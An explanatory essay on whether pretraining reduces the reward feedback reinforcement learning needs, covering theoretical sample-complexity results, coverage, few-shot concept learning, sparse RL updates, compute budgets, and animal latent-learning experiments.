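Before its first game, AlphaGo Zero could already work out the board position that any move would produce, but it still needed millions of training games. In experiments like this, it is hard to separate what a learner already knows from what it has to learn from reward. Theorems separate the two by specifying exactly what the learner knows in advance, but they describe simplified learners and often the worst possible task.

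One small task illustrates most of the results. An agent starts at the root of a binary tree and turns left or right 20 times, which takes it to one of 2^20 = 1,048,576 leaves. One leaf gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0.

### What a perfect map leaves out

Suppose pretraining has taught the agent where every sequence of turns leads, but not which leaf gives the reward. The agent can then search the leaves without repeating any. If all leaves are equally likely, this takes about 524,000 attempts on average and about a million at worst. Turning at random takes about 1,049,000 on average, so perfect knowledge of the tree only halves the number of attempts that need reward feedback. The first failure provides only about a millionth of a bit toward the 20 bits needed to identify the right leaf.

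Now suppose that every leaf pays something, and that the reward is a weighted sum of 50 features the agent can already compute:

r(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w₅₀φ₅₀(x).

Only the weights w are unknown, and each visit to a leaf gives one equation. With two features, a leaf with features (1, 2) and reward 8 gives w₁ + 2w₂ = 8, and a leaf with features (3, 1) and reward 9 gives 3w₁ + w₂ = 9. The solution is w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, so the agent can calculate that a leaf with features (4, 5) has reward 23 without visiting it.

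With 50 features, the agent visits 50 leaves whose feature lists are linearly independent. If row i of the matrix Φ holds the features of leaf i, then r = Φw and

w = Φ⁻¹r.

The agent can now calculate the reward at the other 1,048,526 leaves and go to the best one. Searching every leaf would have taken about 20,000 times as many attempts.

Noisy rewards increase the number of observations needed. With n observations, the average squared error of a least-squares fit at the observed leaves is 50σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If σ is 0.5, a typical error of 0.05 requires 5,000 observations, which is still far fewer than a million.

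### Exploring before there is a reward

An agent that doesn't know how its environment works has to explore to find out. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues proved in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) how much exploration is enough for any later reward function. Their agent first acts for a number of episodes without reward. It then receives a reward function and has to find a policy within ε of the best one, using only the data it has collected.

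1. For each state and time step, the agent invents a reward for being there and learns policies that reach it.
2. It collects data by following policies drawn at random from this set.
3. It estimates the probability of each transition from the data.
4. It plans for whatever reward function it receives.

The agent can ignore states that no policy is likely to reach, because they hardly affect the total reward.

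With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the method needs on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms and smaller terms. No method can always succeed with fewer than about H²S²A/ε². An agent that knows its reward from the start needs about H²SA/ε², so preparing for every possible reward takes about S times as many episodes in the worst case. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the extra episodes as an investment in data that any later task can use.

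This guarantee applies when the agent is told the whole reward function. If the agent has a map and is told that the reward is at leaf 700,000, it can look up the 20 turns that lead there and needs no attempts with reward feedback. If it has to find the rewarded leaf by trial and error, it may still need up to a million attempts.

Jin and colleagues remark that learning the reward is typically not why reinforcement learning needs so much data, because the agent has to visit every important state many times anyway and could learn the reward on those visits. This is a fair point about the total number of episodes, but if a person has to score each state, the number of judgements could be as large as the number of states.

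These bounds also become useless when every possible screen image counts as a separate state. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the approach to worlds described by d features. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) cites a bound for this setting on the order of d³H⁶/ε² episodes, which no longer depends on the number of states. But with 50 features, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 800 trillion episodes before any constant factor, far more than the number of leaves in the tree. Such formulas show which quantities matter, but they are poor estimates of how many episodes a real agent would need.

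### Features that are nearly right

A pretrained network's features will rarely fit a new reward exactly. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that a small error in the fit can remove nearly all of the saving in reward feedback.

Their construction gives each leaf of the tree a list of d random features, each equal to +1/√d or −1/√d. The dot product of a leaf's list with itself is 1. With about 5,600 features, the lists can be chosen so that the dot product for any two different leaves is between −0.1 and 0.1. If leaf k has the reward, we can use its features as the weights, w = φ(k). The predicted reward is then 1 at leaf k and within 0.1 of zero at every other leaf.

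These 5,600 features can therefore describe the reward to within 0.1, whichever leaf is rewarded. If the description were exact, 5,600 suitable observations would determine the weights. But the features are random and give no information about which leaf is rewarded, and every other leaf returns zero, so the agent still has to search up to a million leaves.

The theorem covers agents with two actions and features that predict the value of every policy to within δ. To find a policy within 1/2 of the best with probability 0.9, any algorithm needs at least on the order of

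min{S, 2^H, exp(dδ²/16)}

attempts in the worst case. The bound becomes exponential when δ is larger than about √(H/d). For 20 steps and 5,000 features, √(H/d) is 0.063, so features from a wide network might have to be very accurate to escape it. It holds even when the agent has a perfect map. By contrast, Du and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, in a world without randomness, an agent can learn efficiently if its features predict the best policy's values exactly.

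Even features that describe the best policy perfectly may not be enough. If the only feature is +1 for left and −1 for right, the path to the rewarded leaf is a list of 20 signs. But there are 2^20 such lists, and the reward only shows whether all 20 signs are right. Du and colleagues proved an exponential lower bound for perfect linear policies of this general kind, even when the features separate good actions from bad ones by a clear margin.

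One demonstration would reveal all 20 signs. This advantage of imitation over learning from reward helps explain why recordings of people playing were so valuable in Minecraft and StarCraft.

The single rewarded leaf is an extreme case, since most useful rewards give some credit for getting close. But the construction works with almost any set of features, so a theorem that guarantees efficient learning must assume something about the reward as well as the representation.

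### What video alone cannot show

In the tree, the agent knows which node it is at, but a real agent has to work out its situation from images. Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, asked when an agent can learn to do this from video with no recorded actions or rewards.

If the agent sees a photograph of each node, with different lighting every time, it needs a decoder, a function that assigns photographs of the same node to the same state. Without pretraining, the number of rewarded episodes that the known guarantees require grows with ln|Φ|, where |Φ| is the number of decoders the agent considers. A network with a million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, so ln|Φ| is about 11 million.

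Misra and colleagues proved that pretraining on video can remove this term. After the agent learns to predict future frames, the number of episodes it needs depends on the number of states, actions and steps, but not on the complexity of the decoder. The proof makes three main assumptions:

- The videos show every reachable state often enough, and whoever acts in them doesn't react to visual noise.
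- The networks are able to represent the correct predictions.
- Different states lead to distinguishably different futures.

The pretraining videos don't have to show anyone doing the task. Learning a representation from them reduces the reward feedback the agent needs, although the agent may still have to search a tree of possible actions for the leaf that gives a reward.

The guarantee fails when the background has its own predictable movement. Suppose each image shows four trees with a walker in each, and the agent controls only one walker. The video doesn't show which one unless actions are recorded, so the decoder has to track all four, which can end in 2^80 combinations of leaves. Misra and colleagues proved that in such cases no amount of video or later practice helps an agent that relies on a compact, frozen decoder. For a tolerated error of 0.01, the result covers decoders with up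 to 2^24 (about 17 million) states.

Recorded actions solve the problem, because only the agent's own walker turns when the agent chooses to turn. The researchers tested this by adding ten moving diamonds to the images in a simple navigation game and two shooting games. Features learned from recorded actions still worked well. Features learned by predicting future frames worked less well, with a large drop in the navigation game. Features from a contrastive method failed completely, perhaps because the network could match frames by the diamonds alone.

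The theorem doesn't rule out fine-tuning the decoder later. It also doesn't apply to every video with a busy background, because in many games the player's own movement causes most of the changes on screen.

### Coverage and the number of attempts

Pretraining can also help without revealing anything about the reward function, by making good behaviour more likely from the start. This is coverage, the probability that a policy already gives to good behaviour. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected number of attempts up to and including the first success is

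p + 2(1 − p)p + 3(1 − p)²p + … = 1/p.

Raising p from 0.001 to 0.1 therefore cuts the expected number from 1,000 to 10. In the tree, a fairly small improvement at each fork is enough to raise p this much.

| Chance of the right turn at each fork | Chance of reaching the paying leaf | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00000095 | 1,048,576 |
| 70.8% | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 89.1% | 0.1 | 10 |

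A base model pretrained on many descriptions of similar trees might have such a tendency without any information about where the reward is. If the tendency favors the wrong branches, p falls and the search takes longer than a random one would.

The average success rate can understate how many attempts hard problems require. If p is 0.1 on half of the problems and 0.001 on the rest, the average number of attempts needed for a first success is 505 per problem. Estimating it from the average success rate, which is about 5 percent, would give only 20.

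### Fewer scores or fewer samples

In the discussion so far, every attempt has received a score. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, counted the answers a model generates separately from the answers that are scored. They found that good coverage is necessary to keep the number of generated answers low, but not the number of scored answers.

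They measured coverage as the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the best policy to its probability under the base model. They also assumed that the best policy multiplies the base model's probabilities by a factor that depends on a weighted sum of known features.

| Method | Rewards needed | Answers generated |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, which scores whatever the current policy produces | Can grow with the coverage ratio | Same as the rewards |
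| XPO, which deliberately explores | Depends on the number of features, not on coverage | No efficient procedure known |
| SpannerSampling | Depends on the number of features, not on coverage | Grows with the coverage ratio |

SpannerSampling, the paper's own method, draws many pairs of answers from the base model and computes their features. It requests rewards for a pair only when the difference between the two answers' features points in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered. With 50 features, it soon runs out of new directions, so the number of rewards stays limited however many answers it generates. It then estimates the weights and explores further where the estimated reward is high.

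The method still has to generate a good answer. Foster and colleagues proved that an algorithm of this general type must either score at least an eighth of all possible answers or, in the hardest cases, generate about as many answers as the coverage ratio requires. For the tree, an eighth is 131,072 leaves. A map makes it easy to reach any chosen leaf, but nobody has a map from the features of a good proof to its text, so the practical way to find the proof is to sample until the model writes it.

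Good features can keep the number of answers a person must judge small even when the model rarely succeeds, but the computer may still have to generate a huge number of answers that the judge never sees.

### Why predicting text can produce coverage

A base model is trained to predict tokens, not to succeed at later tasks. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Coverage Principle* why this training can still produce good coverage, and why the model's average loss is a poor measure of coverage.

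They defined a model's coverage profile as the probability that an answer drawn from the training distribution is at least N times less likely under the model:

Cov_N = P[π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N],

where π is the distribution of the data and π̂ is the model. A low value is good. It means that a number of attempts proportional to N will usually find an answer as good as those in the data.

The average loss measures the mean logarithm of the same ratio, so a few terrible predictions can dominate it. Suppose that model A makes every solution 100 times less likely than it is in the data, while model B matches the data on 95 percent of solutions but makes the rest e^200 times less likely. The mean log ratio is ln 100, or about 4.6, for A and 10 for B, so A has the lower loss. But for N = 50, A covers no solutions, while B covers 95 percent.

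The loss can even be infinite while coverage is nearly perfect. If one answer in 10,000 is of a rare type, a training set of 1,000 examples probably won't include it. A model that copies the observed frequencies then gives this type a probability of zero. Its expected loss is infinite, but it misses only 0.01 percent of the answers.

Training favours coverage because the logarithmic loss penalises every example the model makes far too unlikely. If a model gives a share c of n examples less than 1/N of their proper probability, those examples add about cn ln N to its total loss. With enough data, another model will fit better, and training will select it. Chen and colleagues proved that coverage can therefore improve with far fewer examples than it takes to improve the average loss, and with little or no dependence on the length of the answers. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task,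 the loss gap grew in proportion to length but coverage did not. Coverage sometimes got worse during training even as the loss improved.

The main theorem assumes that training can reach the best-fitting model and does find it, and that the data contain good answers. If a tenth of the answers in the data are correct, the model can inherit that coverage, but if none are, learning to predict the data gives no such guarantee. The same limit appeared in practice with Zhang's word problems.

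Good answers can be rare in the data, though. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies text in which most examples state the parity of a string of bits directly and a few work it out step by step. Suppose that 5 percent of a model's answers use the steps and are always right, while the rest are guesses and are right half of the time. Each round of keeping only the correct answers and retraining on them doubles the odds of a worked answer, so five rounds raise the share from 5 to about 63 percent. The reward only has to make the model use more often a method it already learned in pretraining.

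### Coverage can disappear during training

A good starting probability doesn't guarantee quick learning, because reward training changes the policy that generates the next attempts. Suppose that a model gives 15 percent probability to the best answer, with reward 1, 70 percent to a decent answer, with reward 0.9, and 15 percent to a wrong answer, with reward 0. The average reward is 0.78. In its simplest form, a policy-gradient update changes each answer's score in proportion to

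probability × (reward − average reward).

This is 0.033 for the best answer and 0.084 for the decent one. The decent answer gains so much more that the best answer's probability falls, even though the average reward rises.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, call the severe version of this problem "coverage collapse". They constructed a task on which the base model finds the best answer within six attempts on average, so drawing a few answers and keeping the best would work. But a basic policy-gradient method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with 1/√ε, where ε is the tolerated shortfall in reward, even when it can calculate its updates exactly.

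A penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to let the policy improve is too weak to protect the best answer. Huang and colleagues proved that a strong penalty works if training repeatedly replaces the reference model with the latest policy. Each stage makes only a small change, but the changes add up. With these resets, the number of samples grows in proportion to the base model's average 1/p instead of exponentially, for policies that adjust weights on frozen pretrained features and rewards that are linear in those features. DeepSeek's training and ProRL already used such resets.

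Behaviour that the base model almost never produces still takes many rewards to learn. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves, for a simplified language model, that when only the final result earns reward, going well beyond what the base model already covers can take a number of rewards exponential in the answer's length. Scoring each step can greatly reduce this number. In the tree, a judge who says after every turn whether it was right needs to give only 20 verdicts, which supply the 20 bits that identify the leaf.

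Another remedy is to start attempts partway along a path that has already succeeded. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) proves that this can reduce the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial. If the agent starts one fork from the rewarded leaf, it needs two attempts on average to find the right turn. It can then start two forks away, already knowing the last turn, and so on back to the root. The whole path takes about 40 attempts, not counting the work of finding the leaf in the first place.

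### Two savings and their conditions

Pretraining can reduce the reward feedback that reinforcement learning needs through better representation or coverage. A good representation lets the learner predict the reward of attempts it has never made, so the number of scores it needs can depend on, say, 50 features instead of a million possible attempts. This requires the reward to be a simple function of those features, with errors small enough that the learner can still identify the best behaviour.

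Coverage raises the probability p that an attempt succeeds, which reduces the number of attempts the learner needs before it has a success to reinforce, roughly 1/p. This requires pretraining data that makes good behaviour reasonably likely and reward training that preserves that behaviour. Coverage is separate from knowledge of the environment, since an agent can know the whole tree without knowing which leaf to head for, or habitually head for the right leaf without knowing the tree.

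## Whether learning concepts is the costly step

Good features can reduce the number of scores a learner needs. The claim about pretraining goes further and says that acquiring such features is most of the work in a rich domain. The argument runs as follows:

1. Competent behaviour in a rich domain depends on many concepts.
2. A network can acquire these concepts by predicting cheap, unlabelled data.
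3. Once a network has the concepts, a little feedback is enough to attach reward to them.
4. Most of the total cost therefore lies in acquiring the concepts.

The premises don't give a common unit for comparing the cost of learning concepts with the cost of feedback, so they don't establish that learning concepts is the costly step. A small network might need only a hundred judgements to learn which surgical plans are good, but if each one takes a surgeon an hour, they could cost more than the computation used to teach the network anatomy.

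There is good evidence that concepts matter for behaviour. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 experiment in which networks of only six neurons learned to play some Atari games adequately. The networks could be this small because a separate program compressed each frame into a short code for them, without using the score. But competent behaviour also takes habits, such as the backtracking that Llama lacked in Countdown.

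Learning to predict data teaches networks concepts, though not always the ones a task needs. The data are easy to get only where someone has already recorded them, as people have done with text. They also have to include at least a little about the subject, as they did for Zhang's model, where school problems made up 1 percent of the data.

### Learning a category from five pictures

The most exact evidence that attaching a label to what a network has already learned takes few examples comes from image recognition. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, took a network that could classify 1,000 kinds of object and tested it on 1,000 new kinds, such as the coati and the numbat, two small mammals. The network, whose weights stay fixed, turns each image into a list of 2,048 features. The learner averages the features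 from images of a few coatis and does the same for a few numbats, then assigns a new image to whichever average is closer.

With five images of each animal, this rule chose correctly between pairs of new categories 98.6 percent of the time, and with one image of each, 92.0 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. With five images, the rule reached only about 56 percent using features from an untrained network and 66 percent using raw pixels. The main network was trained with category labels, but networks trained without them also did well.

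Sorscher and colleagues derived the error rate from the shape of the representation. All possible images of coatis form a cloud of points in the space of features, and so do all images of numbats. The chance of mistaking a coati for a numbat is H(SNR), the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds the signal-to-noise ratio

SNR = ½ (s + b/m) / √(1/(Dm) + o_b/m + o_a).

- m is the number of examples of each animal.
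- s is the squared distance between the centres of the two clouds, divided by the squared radius of the coati cloud.
- b is positive if the numbat cloud is the larger of the two and negative if it is the smaller.
- D is the effective number of dimensions in which the coati cloud spreads out.
- o_a and o_b measure how much the coati and numbat clouds spread along the line between their centres.

The trained network had a D of about 35. Suppose s = 0.6, the clouds are the same size (so b = 0), and both overlaps are 0.01. With one example, the ratio is 0.3/√(0.0286 + 0.01 + 0.01), or 1.36, which gives an error of 8.7 percent. With five examples, the ratio is 2.25 and the error is 1.2 percent. These assumed values give errors close to the measured averages of 8.0 and 1.4 percent.

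In this example, the distance between the centres is smaller than the radius of either cloud. The clouds are still easy to tell apart because random variation spread over 35 dimensions mostly cancels out when the learner compares distances. If the coati cloud varied in only 5 dimensions and nothing else changed, the one-example error would be 26 percent.

The formula also shows that a few examples are enough for attachment only when the representation already makes the distinction. If s and b are both zero, the error is 50 percent however many examples the learner sees. This would happen with a category such as "photographs taken on a Tuesday", which nothing in training would lead the network to separate from other photographs.

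The theory also fits real brains, with some differences. The same rule reached 84 percent accuracy on recordings from 168 neurons in macaque visual cortex, using five examples of each of 64 artificial objects. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) applied the theory to human brain scans in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*. Differences in accuracy between regions of the cortex came from the distance between the clouds' centres, whereas differences between most layers of artificial networks came from the number of dimensions.

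John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, similarly argues that because a child can learn what "dog" means from a few labelled examples, nearly all the work of figuring out what dogs are must happen without labels. Three yes-or-no labels carry at most 3 bits, enough to pick out one of eight candidate meanings, but there are over a million ways to divide just 20 animals into dogs and others. The child must therefore already have a very short list of likely meanings. Wentworth attributes this list to unsupervised learning, though part of it could be inborn.

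A category can need no example pictures at all. Sorscher's group aligned the image features with features that another network had learned from word statistics. They could then estimate where the coati cloud should lie from the word "coati" alone, which gave 93.4 percent accuracy, slightly better than with one picture.

These results all concern recognition learned from labels, which are more informative than rewards. Recognising a good proof is also much easier than writing one. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a reward model needs few judgements than that a policy needs few attempts.

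### A change of 26 bytes

For policies, researchers can measure how large a change reward training needs to make. The smallest add-on in the Thinking Machines experiments had about 3 million parameters. Morris's group reduced this to 13, using the formula

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

W is one of the network's weight matrices. U, Σ and V describe W's strongest directions, and the matrices P are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v, which many layers can share.

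A Qwen model with seven billion weights answered 91 percent of new school word problems correctly after reinforcement learning with 13 trainable parameters, and 95 percent with 120. Supervised fine-tuning with the same numbers of parameters reached 83 and 84 percent. The paper gives the model's score before this training as 76 percent in one place and 88.2 percent in another, so the size of the improvement is unclear. In a separate run on harder problems, training 13 parameters raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, about two-thirds of the gain from training every weight, which raised it to 55.2 percent.

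At 16 bits each, 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, the same as the phrase "Show all of your reasoning" in plain text. That is too little space to teach a model arithmetic. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training changed only its style, for example by making its answers longer.

This is strong evidence that reward training can work by making a very small change. But finding the change took much more feedback than the 208 bits needed to store it. The word-problem runs used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the set, for a total of 90,000 rewarded attempts. Those rewards carried up to 90,000 bits.

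The finding also depends on the model. Qwen needed about a tenth as many trained numbers as Llama to reach the same performance, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. The models had also been through instruction training, so the results can't be attributed to pretraining alone. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers than smaller ones, as we would expect if they start with more of the relevant knowledge. However, all the tests were in mathematics.

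### How many weights change

Ordinary reward training can change every weight in a model, but it leaves most of them unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training, including some trained with methods that learn directly from people's preferences between answers.

| Training | Weights left unchanged |
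|---|---|
| Reward or preference training, ten published models | 68.5 to 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, one of the ten | 86% |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 6 to 15% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers | 69 to 91% |
| Preference training on unfamiliar answers | About 7% |

The last two rows show that training changes few weights when the text is close to what the model would write anyway, whether or not the method uses reward, so reward is not the main cause. A penalty for moving away from the original model made almost no difference, with 69.8 percent of weights unchanged with it and 68.8 percent without.

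Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models performed as well as the originals or better, and their weights were almost the same. This shows that the other weights could safely stay frozen, but not that anyone could have identified which weights to update without first doing the full training.

Part of the effect comes from rounding. These models store weights in bfloat16, a format with about two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so adding 0.00001 to a weight of 0.01 does not change the stored value. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that reward training consistently makes its visible changes in the same regions of a given model, and that the number format hides many of the tiny changes elsewhere. On this account, the observed sparsity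 is a superficial sign of that regularity. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) again found that reward training changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, but it also measured the changes in bfloat16.

Counting changed weights is a poor way to measure learning. About 94 billion of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 671 billion weights changed (14 percent), although its rewards supplied at most 5.3 million bits. In the four models that Mukherjee's group checked, the average update matrix also had more than 99 percent of the maximum possible rank, so the changes were not confined to a few directions. Morris's experiments are better evidence of how much a model needs to learn because they limit how much it can learn, whereas a count of weights only describes where the changes ended up.

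### Where the computation goes

People who believe that learning concepts takes most of the computation often cite training budgets, which for years supported their view. Ouyang and colleagues reported that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while the reward training that turned it into InstructGPT took 60.

DeepSeek's figures from 2025 are similar. Pretraining its V3 base model took about 2.66 million GPU hours, and the reward training for R1-Zero took about 101,000. Later that year, the company reported that the compute budget for all of V3.2's training after pretraining was more than 10 percent of the compute used for pretraining.

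Other developers have used a much larger share of their computation after pretraining. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said the model's reward training was on the scale of pretraining. In February 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor, said its Composer 1.5 model had used more computation after pretraining than during it.

| Model | Year | Later training as a share of pretraining | What the figure covers |
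|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 1.6% | Reward training |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 2025 | 3.8% | Reward training |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | Over 10% | All later training |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | About 100% | Reward training |
| Composer 1.5 | 2026 | Over 100% | All later training |

These are the companies' own figures, and they don't all measure the same thing. For example, reward training accounts for a larger share of GPU hours than of arithmetic operations, because generating answers uses the hardware inefficiently. Even so, pretraining no longer generally takes far more computation than everything after it.

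This doesn't refute the claim about concepts, because a budget shows how much computation developers chose to use, not how much they needed. For the same reason, the old budgets didn't prove the claim. The first few hundred steps of reward training may attach reward to existing concepts, and the rest may teach skills that the base model never had. Pretraining also teaches a network facts that no task will require and behaviour it can copy, and nobody has worked out what share of the computation goes into learning concepts.

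### Why the units disagree

R1-Zero shows how much the answer depends on what we count. Its base model was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which offer about 44 trillion bits at Ord's rate of 3 bits per token.

| What we count | Pretraining | Reward training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information offered | 44 trillion bits | At most 5.3 million bits | At least 8 million to 1 |
| GPU hours | 2.66 million | 101,000 | 26 to 1 |
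| Material people had to prepare | Existing text to collect and filter | About 208,000 problems with answers | Unknown, possibly below 1 |

The ratio for information is so much larger because each bit of reward took over 300,000 times as much GPU time as a bit of text, based on dividing GPU hours by bits.

Human effort is the hardest to compare. Someone typing one token a second would need about 470,000 years to write the pretraining text, but nobody wrote it for DeepSeek. If people had written the 208,000 problems for DeepSeek, at ten minutes each, they would have spent about 35,000 hours. A developer who pays for feedback but gets text almost free could reasonably call feedback the expensive part, even though nearly all the information came from the text.

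The evidence therefore supports the claim well for information. The claim is less accurate about computation for some models of 2025 and 2026 than it was for those of 2022. It is often false for human effort, which is a reason to want pretraining to reduce the feedback people have to give.

### Rats that learned without food

Psychologists have asked a similar question about animals. In 1929, Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats through a maze with six choice points, once a day, and counted their errors. One group found food at the end from the first day, a second group from the third day, and a third group from the seventh. The rats' errors hardly fell while they found no food, then dropped sharply soon after they first found it.

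Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published a larger version in 1930, using a maze with 14 choice points. One group of rats always found food, one never did, and one found it only from the eleventh day. The group that never found food improved a little. The third group did about as badly until the eleventh day, but by the next day it made about as few errors as the group that had always found food.

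Tolman called this latent learning. Learning 14 left-or-right choices takes 14 bits of information, more than a single meal can supply. The rats had evidently learned the layout while exploring the maze without a food reward, and the food gave them a reason to use it. If the claim about pretraining is right, we would expect this result from ten days of exploration followed by one reward.

But the unfed rats may have received unintended rewards. The experimenters took them out of the maze when they reached the end, which a rat might welcome, and exploring may be rewarding for its own sake. Later experiments on latent learning gave mixed results. The rats also started with abilities that a random network lacks, including senses, control of their legs and an evolved ability to navigate. The experiments show that an animal can learn a layout without food, but not how much of the work of producing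 a competent rat lies in such learning, since evolution had already done a large part of that work.

### Ten bits per second

Another argument from biology compares how much people perceive with how much they do. In 2024, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second, and English is predictable enough that each character carries roughly one bit. Other skilled activities give similar figures.

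A person who acts at 10 bits per second for 16 hours a day would produce about half a gigabyte of behaviour in 20 years. The senses take in 100 million times as much, so people have far more data to predict than decisions to make. Rewards probably come even more slowly than decisions, since few actions have a clear result within a second.

The estimate doesn't show that people learn mostly by prediction, because it doesn't measure learning. The 10 bits per second describe the choices people express, and nobody has a comparable measurement of the reward they receive. Most of the billion bits are repetitive, and the brain discards nearly all of them. People also inherit much of their visual system and many of their motives, so a machine that starts from random weights might divide its learning between prediction and reward quite differently.

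### What prediction may not teach

The objections to the claim mostly concern abilities that reward training seems to build rather than bring out. Programming is the most familiar example. Language models now write better software than we would expect from imitating the code on the internet, most of which is ordinary. Public code also consists mainly of finished files, which rarely show how someone ran tests, misread errors and tried several fixes before one worked. In reward training, a model can practise this process against automatic tests.

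A reader's comment on the Redwood Research blog makes a broader version of this objection. The commenter doubts that reward training merely elicits abilities latent in the base model, because reinforcement learning succeeded before large language models existed and because OpenAI uses so much computation for it. The older successes show that reward can build skills from scratch in games. OpenAI's heavy use of computation is weaker evidence, since a company would also use a lot of it to bring out valuable latent skills.

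However, a model may get better at programming without learning new concepts. If it already understands loops, tests and error messages, it may learn from reward to combine them over hundreds of steps, as smaller models did with arithmetic and string rules. If so, the third premise is too optimistic, because it describes the step from concepts to behaviour as simple attachment. Turning known concepts into a long, reliable procedure can take a lot of practice, and each attempt at a long task takes more computation than an attempt at a short one.

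Long-term judgement, such as a scientist's sense of which projects are worth a year's work, is another possible exception. Papers report what succeeded and seldom describe abandoned plans, so a model trained to predict papers learns from a biased sample. The results of a choice may also take months to arrive.

Yet scientists get very little of this feedback either. A scientist who learned the outcome of one project every three months for 40 years would see 160 outcomes, which would give her at most 160 bits if each were a simple success or failure. That is too little to build judgement from nothing, so she must rely mostly on concepts she already has, other people's experience and smaller signs of progress. This suggests that good judgement needs a rich model of the field, but it doesn't show whether predicting text can supply one.

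Some concepts may form only when a learner acts. Richard Held and Alan Hein tested this in 1963 with pairs of kittens that saw light only during the experiment. In each pair, one kitten walked around a small chamber, and its movements carried the other in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The kittens that walked developed normal responses to what they saw. The passive kittens did not put out their paws when lowered towards a surface and failed to avoid a visible drop.

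Watching may also not be enough because, by Misra's theorem, video without recorded actions can't always show which changes the agent controls. AlphaGo Zero learned about influence and territory while playing to win, without a separate prediction stage. These examples are evidence against the idea that agents can learn every concept from recordings, but they don't rule out learning concepts without any reward by predicting the results of one's own actions, as rats in an empty maze may do.

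The kitten experiment is harder to interpret than it first appears, because the passive kittens began to respond normally within days of being allowed to walk freely in the light. They may have learned to see depth only then, or they may have already seen it and needed only a little practice using it to guide their paws.
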